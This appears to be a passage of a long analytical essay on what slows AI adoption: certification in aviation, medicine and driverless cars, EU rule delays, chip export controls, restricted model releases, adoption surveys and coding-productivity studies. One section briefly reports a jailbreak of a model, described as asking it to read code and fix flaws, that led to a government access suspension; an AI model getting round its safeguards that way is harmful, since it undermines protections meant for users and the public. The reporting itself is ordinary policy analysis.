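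Lower-risk uses have better prospects. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work showing that existing processes can handle learned models up to level C in some cases, such as recognising runway signs. AI used on the ground may avoid most of the problem. EASA says a tool may not need qualification (its approval process for tools) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft flight software if the code then goes through all the normal DO-178C checks. A finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference was an AI system that helps engineers with certification.

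### Medicine approves quickly and adopts slowly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, most of them for reading scans. It cleared nearly all of them through a process in which the maker shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. This is much faster than aircraft certification, partly because the maker often doesn't need a new clinical trial. A doctor usually looks at the scan too, so a software error is less likely to kill someone than an error in an aircraft's flight controls.

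A 2022 law partly addresses the problem of updates by letting device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a program that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it for new scanners and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of nodules in a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release that update without another application. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for broken ribs, may need a new application.

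This approach works for changes that a maker can predict. It is less useful for a hospital assistant built on a general language model, because the next model may do things that neither the maker nor the FDA thought to test.

Approval often takes less time than the steps that follow it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. American clinics didn't get a dedicated billing code for such tests until 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, set a national price only in 2022. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, but one large set of American insurance claims contained only about 15,000 for AI eye tests between 2018 and mid-2023. Claims data don't include AI that hospitals use without billing separately, as they often do in radiology. Even so,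 a faster FDA decision would have done little for a clinic that couldn't get paid for the test.

Some of the most popular medical AI needs no clearance. A program that only transcribes a consultation isn't normally a medical device, which helps explain why doctors adopted AI for paperwork much sooner than for diagnosis.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before it goes on the road. States decide who may run a driverless taxi. In California, one regulator issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public operation, and another decides whether a company can charge passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, got California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018, but couldn't charge for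 driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023.

For much of those five years, the technology and its cost were probably a bigger limit than permits. In Arizona, where the rules were much lighter, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, but the service stayed small for years. Waymo later reported growth from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 400,000 in February 2026, by which time it operated in six American metropolitan areas.

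Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, less than half of the 275 million miles in the calculation above. At 3 million miles a week, they would cover the rest in a little under a year. A large commercial fleet can therefore drive enough miles for the road test, but it has to carry passengers before the result is known.

Passing 275 million miles wouldn't settle the question. Driverless taxis have already been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. It's unclear from the calculation whether to count a death that the software could hardly have prevented. Waymo also drives mostly in cities with good weather, so the national death rate isn't quite the right comparison. And Waymo keeps changing its software. If it released a new version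 every two months, each version would drive only about 26 million miles at that pace, so the total across versions is useful only if the new versions are at least as safe as the old ones.

Waymo has stronger evidence on less severe crashes because they are more common. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but a fair amount of bias would not explain a difference that large.

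Regulators can also suspend a permit after an accident. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a little over a year later.

### Europe has delayed the rules

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, records and human oversight. The Council of the EU gave final approval to changes to the act in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

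| Kind of high-risk AI | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company can sell a hiring tool without meeting the new duties until they take effect, so the change may bring some products to market sooner. Adding these 16 and 12 months to a forecast of when Europeans will get AI products would therefore be a mistake. Existing laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety still apply.

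The delay could also discourage updates. Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A company with an adequate hiring tool might put off a major improvement in 2028 because the new version would have to meet rules that the old one doesn't.

### A rule written for people walking the track

American rules have long required inspectors to check busy railway lines in person, often twice a week. Railways can now also measure the shape of the track with lasers and cameras fitted to trains. Much of this equipment automates measurement without using learned AI, but it shows that a rule specifying a method instead of a result can keep requiring the old method after a new one becomes available.

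The rule allows the new equipment but removes much of the reason to buy it. Suppose a railway spends $100 a week on visual inspections of a stretch of track, and automated inspection would cost $40. If it still has to do every visual inspection, it pays $140 for both. If it could halve the visual inspections, it would pay $90 in total and save $10 a week.

Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, say regulation has slowed automated track inspection even though the technology has shown benefits for safety and efficiency. The three works they cite for this each share an author with their paper, so they aren't independent confirmation. Track workers' unions object that a person can notice problems that measurements of the track's shape miss, such as a blocked drain or a rotten sleeper. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration let railways using the equipment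 cut visual inspections to once a week, though they had asked for twice a month. The compromise lets the regulator compare the two methods while people still check the track.

### What regulators say the time buys

EASA says AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that the extra work AI requires should produce evidence of how a system behaves in normal, abnormal and rare conditions. It also wants operators to watch for declining performance after approval. The FAA prefers to start with low-risk functions and allow more as it gains experience. The AIA, an American aerospace industry body, also asks regulators to concentrate on lower-risk uses first, so the slow start has some industry support.

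*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where more use reveals problems but exposes people to them, from learning by waiting, which gives evidence time to appear but postpones the benefits. In the model, a regulator who doesn't know how or what the company is learning does best by limiting how fast the company can expand and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. California's permits and the FAA's plan to start at level D work somewhat like this.

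In their model, nobody can reverse an expansion. Regulators can ground an aircraft or suspend a taxi permit, so the argument for waiting is weaker for these products than for a technology that nobody could withdraw. But withdrawing a product does not undo the deaths it has already caused, and airlines that have spent billions on a system will resist losing it.

As with Microsoft's GCC High, waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn about the product. The altitude tool allows this because it can record real flights while a pilot makes the decisions. But officials may also delay for a worse reason, which is to avoid blame. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that agencies usually get more blame for allowing something that causes harm than for blocking something useful. An official who approves a faulty landing system may have to explain the crash to a parliamentary committee, but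 won't be summoned for spending three extra years on a good one, because the people it would have saved don't know who they are.

Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite danger for general-purpose AI, where evidence of harm appears slowly while capabilities improve fast. A regulator that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may get hurt if it waits for proof. Aviation regulators can avoid some of this dilemma by keeping a new system away from the flight controls while they study it, but they have no such control over a general chatbot that a pilot consults on a phone before take-off.

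## Export controls, domestic-supply rules and restricted access

If the pension agency were Canadian and had moved to Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, it would have lost access to the model a few days later because the US government barred foreigners from using it.

Governments can restrict chip exports, require buyers to use domestic suppliers, or limit where companies process data. Governments and developers can also withhold a finished model from some users or countries. Some of these barriers do not slow AI development.

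| Barrier | Effect on making AI | Effect on using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Large for laboratories that can't get chips | Large at first, then shrinks as software improves |
| Domestic-supply rules | Large if they cover chips | Large if domestic products are worse |
| Limits on where data can go | Small, except where training needs private records | Moderate |
| Withholding a model | Small, unless the developer's own staff lose access | Large for the people left out |

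### Chips that need two governments' permission

AI companies need chips both to train models and to run them for customers. A shortage slows both, but not for equally long. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that better software cuts the computing needed to run a given AI workload about threefold each year. If a company can't get all the chips it needs for a service, it can wait for the software to make up the difference:

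delay in years = ln(chips needed / chips available) / ln(3)

A company with half the chips it needs waits about 8 months for better software to make up the shortfall, and one with a quarter waits about 15 months. Better software helps somebody who wants AI to do what it can already do, such as drafting pension letters, but not a laboratory trying to build the world's best model, because its rivals get better software too.

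The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In January the government began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China and Macau could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did, and the chips had to be checked by an outside tester in the United States and faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

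In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

China's government had already been keeping most H200s out. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. The article cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, far less than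 an H200 normally costs. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter, or the estimate may be too high.

For a Chinese internet company, Beijing's limit works much like an order to buy Chinese processors. Several of the largest companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Suppose one of them needs 40,000 for a new assistant. By the formula above, it would have to wait about 15 months, even if Washington allowed more H200 sales. If it bought enough Chinese processors to do the work of another 10,000 H200s, the wait would fall to about 8 months, but its engineers would have to adapt the software they wrote for Nvidia's chips.

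Beijing presumably accepts the delay because guaranteed customers help Chinese chipmakers fund the development of better products. If those chipmakers catch up, the US will lose its best means of slowing Chinese AI. If they don't, Chinese companies will keep using worse chips than they could have bought, which would be a serious mistake if Ding is right that national power depends on spreading a technology widely.

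### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or 21 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the full computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Computing for the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use is exempt.

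Linked data centres count together, so a Chinese laboratory can't avoid the rule by renting 500 chips at each of two connected sites. The rule can also cover chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If they don't, the US may restrict their future chip supplies.

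The rule also affects buyers who have nothing to do with China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, because of the risk of smuggling, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US. A Malaysian bank that wants its own chips to detect fraud has to wait for a licence, while an American data centre in Malaysia doesn't. The bank could rent chips from the American company, so the rule may affect who earns money from the bank's AI more than whether the bank uses it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, and warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that don't already have approval.

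These restrictions may not reduce the world's supply of computing. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia's data centre business $44–62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that it wouldn't affect total revenue because many other customers were waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She has an obvious reason to reassure investors, but if she is right, the chips that Chinese laboratories can't use will go to other customers, possibly American laboratories. Export controls would then delay Chinese AI but slightly speed up the leading companies, and forecasts of when anybody will first build a very capable system depend mostly on those companies.

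### French health records on an American cloud

European law lets personal data leave the EU only if it remains properly protected. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending data to the United States, because American surveillance law didn't protect Europeans well enough.

This caused trouble for France's Health Data Hub, which the government had set up to give researchers access to medical records, partly so that they could develop AI. The hub had chosen Microsoft as its cloud supplier, and US law might force Microsoft to hand over the records even if they were kept on servers in Europe. In November 2020 the health minister promised to move the hub to another supplier within two years. In December 2023 the hub was still using Microsoft, and the French data protection authority let it host a new database with the company for three years because no European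 supplier could yet meet its needs.

So the hub could neither use its chosen supplier freely nor find a replacement. The national health insurance fund's board opposed giving the hub a full copy of the fund's records while Microsoft hosted them, which delayed the single data source researchers had hoped for. In medicine, limits on where data can go may slow the development of AI as well as its use.

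An office that only wants a chatbot has an easier time, because the supplier can process its data on European servers. OpenAI began offering business customers data storage in Europe in February 2025, a little over two years after it launched ChatGPT. A cautious buyer might have waited until then to adopt it, but the same servers could then be used by thousands of other customers.

### Who had to wait for Mythos and Astra

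Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. In April 2026 it offered the model only to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, a version of the later Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic's own researchers had been using Mythos Preview since at least March, so the restriction did little to slow development of the next model.

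OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages too, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promising access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access but gave no date, so a hospital's security team outside that group could not know when it would get them.

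### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, including Americans, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do so to be sure of complying.

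Few online services know their users' citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check it. If a pension agency needed such checks, it would have to find out the citizenship of every clerk and contractor before letting them use AI to draft a letter.

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which a partner that CNN identified as Amazon had found, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. But a senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin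 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had been unwilling to deal with the problem.

About two weeks later, the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 started to return the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

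It's hard to tell whether the suspension made anyone safer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had spent the two weeks analysing Fable with Anthropic. That is a better use of a delay than leaving paperwork in a queue, but neither side explained what had changed. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to.

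Unlike an ordinary staged release, this order also restricted which models Anthropic's own foreign researchers could use. They still had access to its older models, so two weeks of restrictions probably did the company little harm. A similar order lasting a year could slow AI research directly, which a pension agency's procurement rules can't do.

Eighteen days is only about 5% of a year, but the uncertainty may matter more to buyers, since a customer that needs AI every day now has a reason to pay for a second supplier or keep its old process running. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. In November the government formally removed a control it had never enforced on the export of model weights, but this doesn't prevent it from sending another letter like the one in June.

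### Open models as a way round

A government can't recall an open-weight model in this way, because users already have copies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If task lengths double every six months, as in the military example, the longest tasks open models can handle are about 37% shorter than those the best closed models can handle. For most office work, that is a much smaller loss than going without AI.

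Open weights also help firms comply with limits on where data can go. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese company DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent Germans' data to China. A German firm could still download DeepSeek's model and run it on a server in Frankfurt without sending any data out of the country.

The firm still needs chips for that server, so open weights help less against chip controls. The four-month lag could also grow if developers stop publishing their best models or can't get enough computing power to train them. An average lag doesn't show how far behind open models are in a particular skill. Genewein and colleagues expect ordinary AI work to become a cheap commodity, except in contests such as cyber-defence, where being slightly behind can mean losing.

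In cybersecurity, the lag also limits how much time a staged release gives defenders. If open models had matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills four months after April, Project Glasswing's members would have had until August to fix their systems before anyone could download a similar model. Companies outside the programme would not have had that head start.

### Does rivalry remove barriers?

Arguably, competition between states will remove most of these obstacles, because a government that fears falling behind won't keep AI out of its own army, ministries and companies for long. Hegseth reasoned this way when he told the Defense Department that moving too slowly was the greater danger. Lutnick said Fable 5's approval would strengthen America's leadership in AI, after critics had complained that the suspension was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. Even the H200 sales fit this reasoning,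 since Nvidia had argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers.

But the same rivalry led Beijing to leave H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of computing power, and led Washington to restrict chips in Malaysia. Each government was trying to slow the other down or depend on it less. Rivalry may well speed up adoption by a country's own users, but it gives governments a reason to add barriers between countries. Some of those barriers also hurt people at home, as the Fable order did.

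Good relations between Trump and Xi Jinping didn't prevent this. The remote-access rule took effect on the day they held a notably friendly summit in Shenzhen, their third that year. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would test the truce. Within a year, Washington had allowed H200 sales, Beijing had blocked most of the imports and Nvidia had stopped shipping. These reversals support Jedlička's criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), of AI scenarios that extend current trends smoothly. He argues that political systems may take up AI at different speeds and that conflict can reverse a trend.

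China has threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire at the end of the month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in some chips and optical equipment. If China cut off those minerals, American data centres, including those of the leading laboratories, could face higher costs or shortages.

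## How fast adoption is moving

If procurement rules, certification and geopolitics delay AI as much as the cases above suggest, the delays should show up in figures on its use. But those figures depend heavily on what counts as use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI, while about 41% of American workers used generative AI on the job.

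### Half of American adults use AI at home

In October 2025, Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population, but that figure doesn't show how much each person used it.

Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of American adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% to 50%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The share of workers using it for their jobs rose more slowly, from 33% to 41%. Employers' approval processes may explain some of the difference, since people don't need permission to use a chatbot at home. Chatbots may also be better at household tasks than at most people's jobs.

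A Census Bureau household survey from June 2025 supports the second explanation. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of adults said somebody in their household had used AI in the past two months, most often to search for information. Only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person. Many households never hire anyone, but people who face almost no barriers to using AI still use it lightly, as Patel would expect.

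### The Census survey and its changing question

The best regular count of firms using AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its adverts could truthfully have answered no to the old question, but would answer yes to the new one.

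The think tank EIG puts the share of firms using AI at 10% in September 2025 under the old wording of the Census question and 17.3% in November under the new one. Nearly all of that jump must have come from the wording. Shortly before the change, adoption appeared to stall, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Adoption has risen steadily since the change. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census series, shows 24.6% by early October 2026.

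The Bureau then had to change the question again, because an executive order made it ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Large firms are more likely to report using AI. Willison calculated average rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21–24% for those with fewer than 50. These figures can't show which firms moved faster, so they don't refute Amodei's claim that startups adopt first. A firm counts as using AI if even one person there uses it, as in the government's inventories. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of using AI at work, a firm of 5 would have a 5% chance of containing a user, and a firm of 300 would have a 95% chance.

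### When will most firms use AI?

The Census share rose from about 18% in December 2025 to about 22% in August 2026. The logistic curve from the first section can turn that into a forecast. If A is the share of firms using AI and K is the ceiling, the monthly rate is:

r = [ln(A₂ / (K - A₂)) - ln(A₁ / (K - A₁))] / months between the two

With a ceiling of 100%, the first logarithm is -1.266 and the second is -1.516. The difference, 0.25, divided by 8 months gives a rate of about 0.0313 per month. The logarithm is zero at 50%, so reaching 50% takes 1.266/0.0313, or about 40 more months. Reaching 90% takes about nine years.

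Other assumptions give very different answers. The times below start from the last figure used in each case.

| Assumption | Reaches 50% of firms | Reaches 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22% in 8 months, ceiling 100% | 3.4 years | 9.2 years |
| Same, but the rate doubles from now on | 1.7 years | 4.6 years |
| Same, but the rate halves from now on | 6.7 years | 18.4 years |
| Same rise, ceiling 60% | 4.8 years | Never |
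| Same rise, ceiling 40% | Never | Never |
| 17.3% to 24.6% in 10.6 months, ceiling 100% | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |

The last row uses the whole series under the November 2025 wording. The few extra months of data bring the 90% date forward from 2035 to 2033, which shows how fragile the forecast is. The Census Bureau also draws a new sample each year, most recently in July 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The new sample caused no obvious jump, though the rise was faster afterwards.

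Firms have predicted AI adoption six months ahead fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the same survey, reports that around the end of 2025 firms expected adoption to reach 22% in six months. It was 21.7% in late June. That is some reason to trust short-term forecasts, but no firm knows how high adoption will eventually go.

At the faster rate in the last row, AI adoption would go from 5% to 50% of firms in about six years. Electric motors took roughly two decades to make a similar climb in American factories. This supports "fast but not instant", but the comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because the motor figure measures how much of the work electricity did, while a firm can count as an AI adopter if one person there uses a chatbot.

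### Unofficial use where approval is slow

Some firms that say they don't use AI are probably wrong. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy and water services. At 26 of them, interviewees said staff commonly used AI tools without approval. One estimated that 80–90% of people did. The other organisation had blocked such tools early, but its managers wouldn't necessarily know what staff did on their phones.

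Slow approval was one of the reasons. An interviewee said an organisation with five-year planning cycles isn't nimble enough to take advantage of a new technology. Another mentioned databases from the 1980s. Somebody also had to pay for approved tools from their budget, whereas ChatGPT was free.

Staff used the unofficial tools to draft reports, summarise regulations and sometimes write code, but no interviewee reported secret use of AI agents. Slow approval seems to have limited how deeply people used AI more than whether they used it at all. A clerk at the pension agency could ask a chatbot about the pension rules on a phone, but couldn't connect an agent to the payment records without approval. The interviewees were describing other people's behaviour, and the 27 organisations weren't a random sample, but I find the distinction between depth of use and use at all convincing.

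Unofficial use can make surveys of firms understate AI use at first and overstate its growth later. Suppose 300 of an energy company's 1,000 employees use ChatGPT without permission. A survey of workers would count all 300, but the manager who fills in a survey of firms may report that the company doesn't use AI. A year later the company buys an approved tool, and 350 people use it. The firm survey now records a new adopter, although only 50 more people are using AI. Part of the rise in the Census figures may therefore come from companies approving what staff were already doing.

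A study of that company would also find that the approved tool did little for productivity, because most of its users already had one.

### What firms do with it and what they pay

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Small businesses show the same gap between trying AI and depending on it. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's small business programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). People who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

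McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) suggests that the largest companies are moving fastest with agents. Of companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*. If legal and security reviews were the main obstacle, large companies should have been slower, though they also have more money and staff for the work. Only 37% of respondents reported a positive effect on profit.

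Fullstory also reports that 32% of McKinsey's respondents had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it with AI coding tools. Building software instead of buying it is one way firms could use AI to avoid a slow procurement process.

Revenue shows much faster growth than any of these surveys. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing provided official figures after months of leaks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

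Anthropic also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026). The share of firms using AI in the Census survey grew by only about 40% in nearly eleven months. Firms that already use AI seem to be increasing their use much faster than new firms are adopting it. This is good evidence for Amodei's view, and it is easy to miss in a yes-or-no survey.

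Spending on AI is still small relative to the whole economy. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, but $100,000 wouldn't pay for one experienced software engineer for a year. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year at that pace, which is about a thousandth of what the world spends on wages.

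OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion a year. About six weeks later, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026), a number OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Such figures usually multiply a recent month's revenue by 12, so they aren't comparable with those in a prospectus, which cover revenue a company has already earned.

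Anthropic's accounts also support the view that takeoff could begin inside AI labs. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge linked to its rising valuation, and its operating loss was $693 million. It could therefore pay for a great deal of research even though three quarters of American firms didn't use AI.

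### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

Software is the easiest place to measure work done with AI. In a group of open-source projects, coding agents' share of commits (saved changes) rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). That count misses AI help that leaves no signature.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company where AI use went much further. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and merge). The company paid for coding tools without limits, so budgets and procurement were hardly an obstacle.

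Developers in one study averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing as developers used AI more. The main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone at once, which could include better models. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero.

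The order itself seems to have done little, since output barely changed when it was announced. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

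AI raised the developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company dealt with this mostly by letting AI do the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss security flaws that nobody had found yet.

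This is some of the best evidence that AI can relieve a bottleneck it has created. But the company could decide for itself to accept less human checking, which an aircraft maker can't do.

### Why 180% more coding became 30% more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked code through later stages on its way to users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code as people type, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

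| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The largest drop comes between lines of code and files, before any reviewer is involved. AI may write long-winded code, or developers may throw much of it away, so much of the 17-fold increase in lines was probably never useful. The drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases is more interesting, because between those two stages people review changes, test the product and decide whether it is ready.

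Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss between commits and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

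Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. Their estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and matter equally (my simplification), a single stage of production looks like this:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(-1/3)

If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. With 2.8 times as much code and people getting twice as much done, output would be 2.3 times as high.

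More new apps have appeared in app stores since mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after release. The apps may be bad, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't cover software that firms build for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since faster coding ran into human limits even in a field with few regulators. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code may also not mean that its research sped up as much, because a laboratory's research has its own slow steps.

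### Little effect on productivity so far

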